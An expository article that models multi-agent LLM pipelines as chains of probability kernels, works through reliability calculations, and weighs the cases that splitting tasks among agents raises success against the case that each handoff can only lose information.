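# Multi-agent LLM pipelines as chains of probability kernels

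## A chain of agents written as probabilities

A multi-agent LLM pipeline is a software system that splits a task among several agents, each built around a large language model (LLM). The agents work in order, and each one's output becomes part of the text that the next one reads. For example, one agent might collect facts from a document, a second weigh them and a third write the answer. A handoff is the passing of a message from one agent to another, including any step that turns an agent's actions into a message. An LLM picks each word at random from probabilities that it computes anew for that word, so the same pipeline can give different answers to the same question on different runs. A description of the pipeline therefore has to state how likely each outcome is, and the obvious starting point is the probabilities of each agent's outputs.

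Researchers disagree about how chaining agents affects the result, though they can all state their positions in the same notation. Some hold that chaining raises the chance of success, others that each handoff can only lose information. Some expect to predict a whole pipeline's behavior from measurements on its parts, while others report failures that no part shows on its own.

That notation goes back to a short position paper. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, wrote composed language models as graphical models: diagrams in which each node is a random variable and the arrows show what each variable depends on. Their variables were strings of text instead of numbers. The simplest case has a question Q, an intermediate "thought" T and an answer A:

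p(A, T | Q) = p(T | Q) × p(A | T, Q)

The vertical bar means "given". Here one model writes both the thought and the answer, but the formula would be the same if a different model wrote the answer, so a reasoning step and a handoff are mathematically the same kind of thing. Dohan and colleagues also tested two agents playing Twenty Questions, where Alice knows a concept and Bob has to guess it from her yes-or-no replies. They described the pair as two interacting Markov chains that exchange strings. They sampled 50 conversations per concept from Google's LaMDA model, which solved 29% of the tasks.

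Later work generalized the idea. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) represents many kinds of AI model, including the transformers behind today's LLMs, as diagrams of connected processes. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (Zhang, 2025) treats language models as Markov kernels, which probability theory uses to describe a random step from one state to another. In Zhang's account, producing a single word is already a short chain. Two deterministic stages turn the text into a list of numbers, and a last stage turns those numbers into a distribution over the next word.

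### From a language model to an agent

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, define a model as a function. It takes any sequence of up to K tokens, where K is the size of the model's context window, and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. To write a longer text, the software samples one token, appends it to the sequence and calls the function again. The probability of a whole text y, made of tokens z₁ to z_L, given a prompt x, is then a product:

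p(y | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(z_L | x, z₁, …, z_L₋₁)

An LLM gives a probability distribution over whole texts as well as over single tokens. In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) use the probability of generated text to monitor a chain of agents that builds insurance risk models. They point out that a model can give high probability to text that is fluent but wrong, so they fit a separate calibration function on validation runs to convert the probability of the text into the probability that the agent did its job.

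An agent is a language model together with its prompt, its tools and the rule that updates its context, which is all the text the agent reads before it produces its next output. Changing any of these changes the distribution of the agent's outputs. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026) describes an engineering system whose agents all run on one model, Claude Opus 4.6, but differ in their system prompts, their tools and a memory of lessons from earlier runs. The model behaves as a different kind of specialist under each prompt, so these are probabilistically different agents even though they share the same network.

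After an agent calls a tool and receives a result, software applies the update rule to determine what the agent sees next. The simplest rule appends the result to the existing context. *Agent-R1* (2025), a framework for training agents, makes the update an explicit context-construction rule, which may append, summarise or reorganise the history. *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies* (Stephens and Salawu, 2025) treats the update rule as a defining part of an agent, alongside the model.

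An agent may go through dozens of such internal steps before it sends a message to the next agent. Only the message affects the rest of the pipeline, so the probability of a message is the sum of the probabilities of all the internal routes that end in it. A tool with no randomness, such as a calculator, needs no special treatment because it gives probability 1 to a single output for each input.

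### Kernels, composition and the joint distribution

What remains after this adding-up is a kernel: a rule that gives, for each possible input, a probability distribution over outputs. Write K(y | x) for the probability of output y given input x. Two conditions define a kernel. No entry is negative, and for every x the entries K(y | x) sum to 1 over all y. When inputs and outputs are finite in number, as in *Semantic Channel Theory* (2026), the kernel is simply a table with one row per input and one column per output, in which every row sums to 1. Messages of limited length over a fixed vocabulary are finite in number, so the table is enough here. (Zhang's definition also covers continuous quantities, with integrals in place of sums.)

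A language model's next-token table is finite but can be far too large to write down. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries in the table for GPT-3, a model from 2020, at about 10 to the power 9,632. We can still reason about such a table and sample from it by running the model.

Composition means running one kernel on the output of another and then summing over the intermediate outputs. If K takes x to y and L takes y to z, the composite is

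(L ∘ K)(z | x) = Σ_y K(y | x) × L(z | y)

The probability that two consecutive agents produce z is found by multiplying the probability that the first agent writes an intermediate message y by the probability that the second turns y into z, then adding up these products over every possible y. If the kernels are written as tables, this is matrix multiplication. The result is also a kernel, so two adjacent agents can be treated as one larger agent. It makes no difference which neighbours are combined first.

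Now take three agents. A reads the task x and writes a message a, B reads a and writes b, and C reads b and writes the final answer c. Using each agent's letter for its kernel as well, the joint distribution, meaning the probability of each complete combination of outputs, is

P(a, b, c | x) = A(a | x) × B(b | a) × C(c | b)

The user of the pipeline sees only c. Summing the joint distribution over everything the user does not see gives the marginal distribution of the final answer:

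P(c | x) = Σ_a Σ_b A(a | x) × B(b | a) × C(c | b)

The composite C ∘ B ∘ A gives the marginal distribution of the final output for a given input. It contains less information than the joint distribution over all the agents' outputs, because two pipelines can be right equally often even if one makes its mistakes early and the other late.

In practice the sums have too many terms to compute, as Dohan and colleagues noted. The usual substitutes are to keep only the most probable intermediate text, or to run the chain several times and count the answers. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) builds the second approach into a programming language. A developer writes the sequence of model calls once, and the software runs many copies of it and returns a distribution over results.

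### The chain rule and the pipeline assumption

The formula for the three agents combines a fact of arithmetic with an assumption about engineering. The fact is the chain rule of probability:

P(a, b, c | x) = P(a | x) × P(b | x, a) × P(c | x, a, b)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for every system, including one whose agents share a notebook or secretly copy each other. We therefore can't learn anything about a particular system from it.

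The pipeline formula drops x from the second factor, and both x and a from the third. This assumes the Markov property, meaning that the next output depends on the past only through the current input. For example, once b is known, learning the task or what A wrote does not change the probability of c. Whether the property holds depends on what the designers put into each agent's context.

Some real pipelines meet the condition by construction. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) uses a Collector that reads the original text and writes a neutral report, an Evaluator that reads only the report, and a Decider that reads only the Evaluator's assessment and assigns a label. The clinical system *MARC v1* (2026) also has three agents in a row, but each receives the user's original input together with the output of the agent just before it. The third factor then becomes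 C(c | x, b). For any fixed task, the messages still form a Markov chain because x is constant in every kernel, but C now receives the task directly as well as through A and B. *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for branching workflows. Every agent sees the query but forwards only its own answer, not the material it read. Evidence found by an early agent therefore reaches later agents only if every agent along the way restates it in its answer.

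At the other extreme, each agent sees all earlier outputs. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay et al., 2026) compares this fully connected design with a strict sequence, using four agents. In the fully connected version, every factor conditions on all the earlier messages, so the last conditions on three. For any workflow without loops, *From Agents to Edges* (2026) draws an arrow wherever one agent's message enters another's context. Each agent then contributes one factor, which conditions on the messages from its incoming arrows and whatever part of the task the agent can see. In a straight pipeline, each agent after the first has one incoming arrow.

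All this assumes that only text passes between agents. In *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography*, Bai and Eisner (2025) show how an ordinary way of saving computing time can violate this assumption. Their software lets one agent reuse the internal encodings that the model computed when another agent wrote a message. These encodings can carry traces of the sender's private context, so the receiver may get information that is not in the message's text.

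### Three agents, eight paths

There are far too many possible texts to treat each one as a state in a worked example, so the usual simplification is to label each output as right or wrong. Ganguly and colleagues do this by extracting an answer from each agent's output and comparing it with the known solution. Each label merges many texts into one state. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, a model first writes a plan for a small programming problem and then writes the code. Five runs produced three different programs, one of them three times. Labeled as right or wrong, these runs become four failures and one success, because two of the programs compute the same wrong formula in different notation.

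Suppose agent A is right with probability 0.90. Agent B is right with probability 0.95 if its input was right and 0.20 if its input was wrong. For agent C, the two figures are 0.95 and 0.10. The 0.20 and 0.10 are recovery probabilities, the chances that an agent given a wrong input still produces a right output. Each of the three agents can be right or wrong, so there are eight paths through the pipeline.

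| A | B | C (final answer) | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.81225 |
| right | right | wrong | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 0.04275 |
| right | wrong | right | 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.00450 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.90 | 0.04050 |
| wrong | right | right | 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.95 | 0.01900 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 | 0.00100 |
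| wrong | wrong | right | 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.10 | 0.00800 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 | 0.07200 |

The eight probabilities sum to 1 and together form the joint distribution. Adding the four rows in which C is right gives the marginal probability that the final answer is right, 0.81225 + 0.00450 + 0.01900 + 0.00800 = 0.84375. The probability that no agent makes an error is lower, at 0.812. The difference, about three runs in a hundred, comes from runs in which at least one agent was wrong and a later one corrected the error. More than half of it comes from B correcting A.

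People often estimate a chain's reliability by multiplying the success rates of its links, but the product 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 is only the probability of the error-free path. Custers and Aslansefat use a similar rule in the last step of their insurance model, where the workflow counts as successful with probability 0.99 if modelling, review and explanation all succeed, and 0.01 otherwise. Applied to A, B and C, that rule would give a success probability of 0.806. The rule is sensible where a failed review should stop the work by itself, but if only the final answer counts, it leaves out the cases where a later agent repairs an earlier error.

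Composing B and C into a single agent gives the same total. If A's message is right, the combined agent is right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075. If A's message is wrong, that probability is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.27. Weighting these by the probabilities that A is right or wrong gives 0.90 × 0.9075 + 0.10 × 0.27 = 0.84375. The pair's recovery probability, 0.27, is higher than that of either agent alone because C may correct an error that B misses.

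The gap between A's own 0.90 and the pipeline's 0.844 does not show that B and C do harm unless A's message could already serve as the answer to the task. In most pipelines, A does only the first part of the work, so a right message from A is a right extract or a right plan, not an answer for the user. The four rows that end in a wrong answer total 0.156, but this total does not show which agent is responsible.

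The table's labels, "right" and "wrong", may lack the Markov property even if the *texts* have it, because wrong messages are not all alike. Suppose C repairs 20% of the errors that B introduces but only about 4.4% of those that B inherited from A, perhaps because the inherited errors come from tasks that are hard for every agent. C's average recovery probability over all the wrong messages it receives is still 0.10, and the final answer is still right with probability 0.844. But the third row of the table doubles to 0.0090 and the seventh falls to 0.0035. Replacing A with a better agent would also change the mix of errors reaching C, and therefore the 0.10. Measured averages give the right total for the pipeline that produced them, but calculating the probabilities of separate paths, or of outcomes in a modified pipeline, requires the stronger assumption that the label alone contains all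 the relevant information. Ganguly and colleagues call their own factorisation over right and wrong outputs a modelling assumption and say that it does not describe how the messages came about.

### Putting the whole transcript into the state

Many pipelines copy the full history into every context, and PPDL does so by default. In the programming example, the second model call receives one sequence containing the original problem, the first call's plan and the new instruction. When the full history is copied, C reads x, a and b. Its output can depend on any of them, so the messages no longer have the Markov property.

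A change of bookkeeping brings it back. Let the state be the whole transcript so far instead of the latest message:

s₀ = x, s₁ = (x, a), s₂ = (x, a, b), s₃ = (x, a, b, c)

Each agent's turn produces the next state by appending a message to the current one. The next state depends only on the current state because the current state contains all the past messages. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) applies the same idea to single tokens. A model whose next token depends on the previous K tokens becomes an ordinary Markov chain when the state is the whole window of K tokens. Zekri and colleagues built a small example with a vocabulary of only 0 and 1 and a window of three tokens. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible sequences of one to three tokens, so the table has 14 rows and 14 columns. Each row has just two entries above zero, one for each token that could come next. When the window is full,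 adding a token removes the oldest one.

The state has to include anything else an agent can read. If agents keep a memory across runs, as in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, the state has to include the contents of that memory. Otherwise, each run will depend on earlier runs in a way the model does not capture.

Treating the transcript as the state always works, but it adds little because the Markov property then just restates the chain rule. It also requires many more probabilities to be measured. With right and wrong labels, C needs two probabilities in the strict pipeline, one for each label of its input. If C reads both a and b, it needs four, and an agent at position n that reads the full history needs 2 to the power n − 1. Ten agents require 19 measured probabilities in a strict chain and 1,023 with full history. Ganguly and colleagues avoid that growth with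 an approximation in which each incoming message shifts the receiver's risk separately and the shifts are added on a log-odds scale.

The extra numbers describe real behaviour. Suppose C can see A's right message next to B's wrong one, and this raises its chance of a right answer in that case from 0.10 to 0.60. The pipeline then succeeds with probability 0.866 instead of 0.844. But C can also see A's wrong message next to B's correction. If this lowers its chance of a right answer in that case from 0.95 to 0.80, the pipeline's probability of success falls to 0.863.

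The Markov property is also easy to confuse with a stronger condition. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls its assumption "context sufficiency (inter-agent Markov property)". It requires that an agent would give the same probabilities to its outputs whether it read only its own prompt or the full transcript so far. If this holds, all the agents share one model, and a fixed rule builds each prompt, then a run of the team has the same distribution as one long transcript written by that model. The paper treats the condition as an idealisation that fails when prompts compress or hide the history. An agent comes close to meeting it if it answers from retrieved documents and doesn't need the exact wording of the search query that found them.

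The Decider that never sees the original text satisfies the Markov property because its only input is the Evaluator's message. The property doesn't guarantee that this message contains everything the Decider needs, so the Decider might decide differently if it also saw the original.

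## The view that dividing a task raises its chance of success

Designers split tasks despite this risk because they expect each agent to do its own part better than one agent would do the whole. Practitioners often hold a cruder version of this view, which Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* describes as the assumption that "more agents are better". In December 2025, Stephens and Salawu of Google Cloud AI framed the expectation in terms of probability, describing every agent design, from a single looping model to a team, as a way of making the right actions more likely.

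### An agent as a chain of actions

In their model, an action consists of a tool, an argument for the tool and the result that comes back, such as a web search, its query and the pages found. The agent begins in a state s₀, which a prompt template builds from the initial context c. Each action changes the state, and the next action depends on the new state:

P(a₁, …, a_n | c) = P(a₁ | s₀) × P(a₂ | s₁) × … × P(a_n | s_n₋₁)

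These probabilities also depend on the inference functional F and the state update u. F covers everything that turns a state into an action, meaning the model and any prompting technique or search procedure around it. The state update u updates the agent's context and may draw on everything that has happened so far. Stephens and Salawu write the agent as A(a | c), with F and u as superscripts.

Their standard example is ReAct, a widely used loop in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and starts again. Each link in the chain has two factors, the probability of the thought given the state and the probability of the action given both. Summing over all thoughts gives the probability of the actions alone. Stephens and Salawu point out that this differs from the probability the same model assigns to those actions when it writes no thoughts, and they call the difference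 the key insight behind ReAct. The algebra shows only that the two probabilities can differ. Experiments are needed to show that thoughts make the *right* actions more likely.

The designer chooses F, u and the starting prompt to maximize P(a* | c), where a* is a target sequence of actions. This aim is stricter than getting the right final answer, because it excludes runs in which a later agent repairs an error, as in the example with agents A, B and C, and runs that take any other acceptable route. Summing over all acceptable sequences would include these runs, but the paper uses a single target sequence.

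### Two agents and five factors

Now suppose that Agent 1 hands the middle of the job to Agent 2 and then finishes the job itself. Write G₁, G₂ and G₃ for the three groups of actions, and c₁ and c₂ for the contexts that the agents pass to each other. Up to a change of letters, Stephens and Salawu's formula is

P(G₁, G₂, G₃ | c) = ∫∫ A₁(G₁ | c) × P(c₁ | G₁) × A₂(G₂ | c₁) × P(c₂ | G₂) × A₁(G₃ | c₂) dc₁ dc₂

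Take a request to explain why an online shop's sales fell in March. The factors follow the order of the work:

1. A₁(G₁ | c) is the probability that Agent 1 takes the right opening actions given the request, such as finding out which databases exist.
2. P(c₁ | G₁) is the probability that those actions lead to a particular brief for Agent 2.
3. A₂(G₂ | c₁) is the probability that Agent 2, a database specialist, runs the right queries after reading that brief.
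4. P(c₂ | G₂) is the probability that the queries lead to a particular report back to Agent 1.
5. A₁(G₃ | c₂) is the probability that Agent 1 takes the right closing actions after reading the report.

The double integral runs over every brief and report the agents might have written, which removes the messages and leaves only the actions.

Factors 2 and 4 have no counterpart in a single ReAct loop, where the update only appends each result to the history. Stephens and Salawu regard them as new things to optimise. A designer can change what goes into the brief without retraining either model, and the agents can also improve it while the system runs. The ideal brief would maximise the probability of the specialist's target actions and lead to the report that best prepares Agent 1 for its closing actions. To find it, Agent 1 could ask Agent 2 what it would do with a given brief before either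 acts on it. This is what the paper means by collaboration and negotiation.

Tuning the handoff cannot raise the chance of success above that of the best brief. With everything else held fixed, each possible brief has some chance of leading to a successful run, and the overall chance is the average of these, weighted by how often Agent 1 writes each brief. Suppose a good brief leads to success 92% of the time and a poor one 60%. If Agent 1 writes the good brief in 80% of runs, the overall chance is 85.6%. Raising that share to 95% gives 90.4%, and the maximum is 92%. Stephens and Salawu concede that a full search is infeasible, that most real tools don't allow a trial run, and that the best available probability may still be low.

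### What each design lets the designer change

The paper calls the adjustable parts of a design its "degrees of freedom" and compares seven strategies by them.

| Strategy | What the designer can change |
|---|---|
| ReAct | The starting prompt and the state update |
| Composable inference | The arrangement of model calls behind an action |
| Deep thinking | The arrangement of model calls and the model's parameters |
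| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters |
| Control flow | The division of actions into steps, with a separate prompt and state update for each |
| Several agents without collaboration | The division of actions between agents, and each agent's logic, prompt and state update |
| Several agents with collaboration | The same, plus the probabilities of the messages they pass |

In the paper's notation, control flow has the same parameters as several agents that do not collaborate. In control flow, a program decides which prompt and tools apply at each step, and one model can run every step. A designer can therefore divide up the actions without adding a second agent, and the only new parameter a second agent adds is the handoff.

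More parameters also don't guarantee a better system. If a two-agent design can imitate the one-agent design exactly, for instance by passing the whole context to an identical model, then its *best* setting is at least as good, but the designer still has to find it. The table lists what can be adjusted but gives no estimate of how much any adjustment would help.

Stephens and Salawu treat parallel work in the same way. Two branches X and Y start from the same state s, and a further agent combines their results into actions Z:

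P(X | s) × P(Y | s) × P(Z | s_X, s_Y)

They describe this as a graph of Markov chains and call recombination a separate problem. The benefit of branching depends on whether the task needs both branches to succeed. If it does, and each succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed in 81% of runs, the same rate as doing them in turn, though running them in parallel is faster. If the branches are two attempts at the same job, at least one succeeds in 99% of runs, but the last agent then has to recognise which. Both figures assume that the branches fail independently once s is fixed, though a mistake in s can mislead both.

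### When division pays

Stephens and Salawu offer an argument but no experiments. Because a probability is never above 1, adding an action to a chain can't raise the chance of overall success. They conclude that shorter sequences with fewer options at each step give the best chance of success, and that an agent with its own prompt and tools will do better on its part of the task than a generalist.

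The weak point is the step from shorter sequences for each agent to a better result overall. Giving four of ten actions to a specialist doesn't remove them from the task. All ten still have to go right, and now two handoffs do as well. Some invented numbers show what this means. An agent that gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.93 completes all ten with probability 0.48. Move four steps to a specialist with a rate of 0.98, and let each of the two handoffs succeed with probability 0.97:

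0.93⁶ × 0.98⁴ × 0.97² = 0.56

Dividing the task helps here. With a handoff reliability of 0.88, the same calculation gives a success probability of 0.46, which is lower than the single agent's. The break-even reliability is about 0.90, but it depends on how many steps the specialist takes over, because two handoffs reduce the chance of success by the same factor whether the specialist improves one step or four. If the specialist took over only one step, each handoff would have to succeed more than 97.4% of the time for division to help.

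Critics of multi-agent systems start with the reliability of handoffs, which the paper doesn't discuss. Tran and Kiela argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) that a message can never carry more information about the answer than the context it came from.

In a supplement, Stephens and Salawu account for the overhead of dividing a task by replacing the goal with P − λ × CollabCost, where CollabCost covers delay, tokens and added complexity, and λ sets how heavily it counts. In the favourable case above, division adds 0.078 to the probability of success. If the penalty were 0.01 per thousand extra tokens, about 7,800 extra tokens would cancel that gain. The paper gives no method for choosing λ, a choice that amounts to deciding what a successful run is worth.

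The formula's fifth factor also has a gap, because it makes Agent 1's closing actions depend only on c₂, the report it gets back. Taken literally, this means Agent 1 no longer has the request or its own opening actions, so it can finish the job only if the specialist's report restates whatever matters. Real systems usually avoid this. *OneDayAgent* (2026), for example, keeps the original request as an overall goal while the subtasks run. The fifth factor would then be A₁(G₃ | c, G₁, c₂), which the paper's general definition of the state update allows. The change mostly favours division, because an agent that still has the request can detect when a report fails to answer it.

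In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) studied the tasks of tracking a changing state, recalling a fact and following a chain of linked facts. For each task, they derived bounds on how many agents are needed, how much the agents must communicate and how much time they can save. They proved that communication helps in some regimes, but that there are hard limits when agents or bandwidth are scarce.

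### Longer tasks and repeated attempts

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the view its most general mathematical support. They describe a task by its depth d, the number of steps in sequence, and its width w, the number of different capabilities that each step requires. If an agent exercises each capability correctly with probability q, it gets a step right with probability s = q^w. A single agent has to get every step right:

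S_single = s^d

The team has N agents and an aggregator. Whenever at least one agent has the right answer, the aggregator picks it with probability r:

S_multi = [r × (1 − (1 − s)^N)]^d

The printed definition puts r outside the brackets, so r applies only once. Anchan and Sen (2026) noticed in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that the proofs require r inside the brackets, as in the version given here. With s = 0.9, N = 3, r = 0.95 and ten steps, the team succeeds with probability 0.59 if r applies at every step and 0.94 if it applies only once.

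Tang and colleagues measure the team's relative gain, (S_multi − S_single) / S_single. Let f be the team's success rate on one step divided by the single agent's. For a task of depth d, the gain is f^d − 1. When f is above 1, the gain grows without limit as depth increases. It also grows with width, but only up to (rN)^d − 1.

The proof assumes that f is above 1, meaning the team is already more likely than the single agent to succeed at each step. This advantage compounds with each step, but so would a disadvantage. If r is 0.88 instead of 0.95, f drops to 0.977, and over ten steps the team's success rate is 21% lower than the single agent's. Even when the team's relative advantage grows with task length, its absolute advantage can shrink, because both success rates fall towards zero as tasks get longer.

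The formula also doesn't match the system it describes, because it pools the agents' work at every step. In the debate systems that Tang and colleagues study, the agents exchange whole solutions over several rounds, and the aggregator produces one final answer at the end. If the agents' solutions are independent and the aggregator chooses only once, the success rate is r × [1 − (1 − s^d)^N]. The table compares the two formulas for the same values as before.

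| Depth | One agent | Three agents, choice at every step | Three agents, one choice at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.593 | 0.688 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.015 |

With a single choice at the end, the team's chance of success is at most rN = 2.85 times the single agent's, however deep the task. Checking every step lets this ratio grow without limit as the task gets deeper.

The experiments show the predicted trend. Tang and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to compare one agent reasoning step by step with debates among four to six agents, including the one that summarises. On 900 synthetic math problems with depths and widths from 2 to 4, both systems became less accurate as problems got harder, but the debate's relative gain rose, more with depth than with width. The same pattern appeared, with larger gains, on 2,500 writing tasks that asked for K sentences containing K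 given keywords. The two systems' prose was nearly equal in quality, and the single agent scored lower mainly because it more often missed constraints such as a required keyword. Depth in the writing test is the number of sentences, which is also the number of keywords, so a deeper task has more constraints as well as more steps.

The systems have unequal budgets in both experiments. Anchan and Sen observe that, in the theory, the team makes N calls at each step where the single agent makes one. A fairer comparison would also give the single agent N attempts and a vote. The agents in a debate all work on the whole problem, so this is evidence for repeated attempts more than for division. Tang and colleagues suggest that splitting a task into subtasks extends the same idea, but they leave the proof to later work. Their formula also has no term for coordination overhead. *Language Model Teams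 as Distributed Systems* (2026) cites evidence that teams tend to gain on tasks that divide cleanly but can do worse on sequential or tightly coupled ones, because of communication overhead and coordination errors.

### A million steps without an error

The strongest practical result for division comes from MAKER, a system that checks every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models of 2025 that had to write out the whole solution were reliable only up to five or six disks.

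MAKER gives each move to a separate agent, whose prompt contains the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returns the next move and the resulting position, and both go to the next agent. The pipeline has the Markov property by design, and its handoffs are unusually safe because a short list of disks contains everything the next agent needs.

Division alone would not have been enough. The model that ran the full task was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. A table in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* puts its error rate at 0.0022 per step, so an unchecked chain would make its first mistake after about 450 moves on average. MAKER therefore samples several answers to each step and accepts the first one that is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival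 answer, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With k = 3 and an error rate of 0.0022, a step goes wrong about once in 93 million times, and the formula gives a 98.9% chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right. With k = 2, the chance would be 0.6%. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues projected a cost of about $3,500, compared with $9,400 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which had a slightly lower error rate. The full run had no errors.

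Voting also covers the handoff, since two answers count as the same vote only if both the move and the resulting position match. The paper cuts the task so finely mainly because two answers from agents that each made many moves would agree only if every move agreed, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per agent. At gpt-4.1-mini's error rate, the rise starts slowly. With k held at 3, the paper's cost formula gives a cost only about a quarter higher when each agent makes 100 moves, and nine times as high at 1,000. The formula uses the same error rate per move however many moves each agent makes, so if longer contexts cause more mistakes, the case for small steps is stronger than these figures suggest.

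The voting formula also assumes that errors are independent, and some weren't. Step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong answers sampled, the model had read one peg from the wrong end, mistaking its bottom disk for its top one. If the model had made that mistake more often than it got the move right, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win. MAKER reduces this risk by discarding answers that run past 750 tokens or break the required format, on the theory that both are signs of faulty reasoning. Accuracy did fall to around 90% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding badly formatted answers, instead of repairing them, also reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

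*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) likewise credits the combination of tiny subtasks with a check on each. MAKER did not have to work out the division itself, because its prompt contained a complete strategy. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the lab's own account, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program of a few lines also solves the puzzle; they chose it to measure execution. *LEAD* (2026) studies the same one-step-per-call design on the Towers of Hanoi and a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, again with the best strategy in the prompt. *InfiAgent* (2026), which describes a framework for long-running agents, considers MAKER's use for open-ended research limited.

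Meyerson and colleagues made a start on the harder problem of having agents decide how to split a task, using multiplication as the test. Some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the system repeats this until the pieces are small enough to solve. Using gpt-4.1-mini throughout, it solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and reached 95% on six-digit numbers once the voting margin was high enough. Accuracy rose with the number of votes in both cases. However, multiplication has a textbook method for breaking it into steps, which most tasks people give to agents lack.

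A comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues, reported by Anchan and Sen, shows how much the choice of division matters. They tested six frameworks that design multi-agent systems automatically. Sampling one model repeatedly and taking its most common answer beat these frameworks in almost every case, often at less than a tenth of the cost. On one task with a lot to read, the automated frameworks also failed, but a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

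## The view that handoffs can only lose information

Even when the work is divided well, agents have to pass their results in messages, and the receiving agent sees only what the sender wrote. Tran and Kiela's argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* applies to any message a sender could write. It rests on the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its source.

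### What a message can carry

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Let Y be the right answer to a task and C the context that an agent reads. Then

I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y), the entropy of Y, measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone reads C. It is the average of −log₂ P(y) over the possible answers, in bits. H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading C. A yes-or-no answer with even odds has an entropy of one bit, so I(Y; C) is 1 if the context determines the answer and 0 if the context is irrelevant.

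Now let M be a message that an agent writes after reading C and nothing else. Y, C and M then form a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

The proof takes two lines. We can count the information that C and M jointly carry about Y in either order:

I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

The term I(Y; M | C) is the information about Y that the message adds for a reader who already has the context. It is zero because the message came from the context alone. Therefore, I(Y; C) − I(Y; M) equals I(Y; C | M), which can't be negative. This difference is the information about Y that the context would still give someone who has read the message.

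In a simple example, a machine part is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The context contains three independent test results, each right 80% of the time. One agent reads them and passes on only the majority verdict. A second agent relays that verdict but reverses it one time in ten.

| What the reader sees | Information about the part | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three results | 0.594 bits | 89.6% |
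| The majority verdict | 0.518 bits | 89.6% |
| The relayed verdict | 0.313 bits | 81.7% |

The majority verdict carries less information than the three results but gives the same accuracy, because the best guess from three equally reliable tests is the majority. However, a reader who sees only the majority verdict can't tell how sure to be. A unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time and a split one only 80%, which would matter to an agent deciding whether to order a fourth test.

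### A single agent that imitates the team

Since less information doesn't always mean lower accuracy, Tran and Kiela add a second step that compares error rates directly. C is now everything a single agent would have in its context, including its own earlier reasoning. In the team, some agent turns C into a message m with probability q(m | c), and a later agent turns the message into an answer ŷ by some rule δ. The single agent can do both jobs itself. It draws a message from the same distribution and applies the same rule:

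δ_C(ŷ | c) = Σ_m q(m | c) × δ(ŷ | m)

This is ordinary composition of kernels. The single agent gives every answer with the same probability as the team, so it has the same error rate. It may also have a better rule that doesn't use the message. The lowest error rate achievable from C is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable from M.

"Achievable" covers every mathematically possible rule, including rules that no language model follows. Anchan and Sen point out that such theorems assume a single agent whose accuracy doesn't depend on how much text is in its context, an assumption that measurements of long contexts often contradict.

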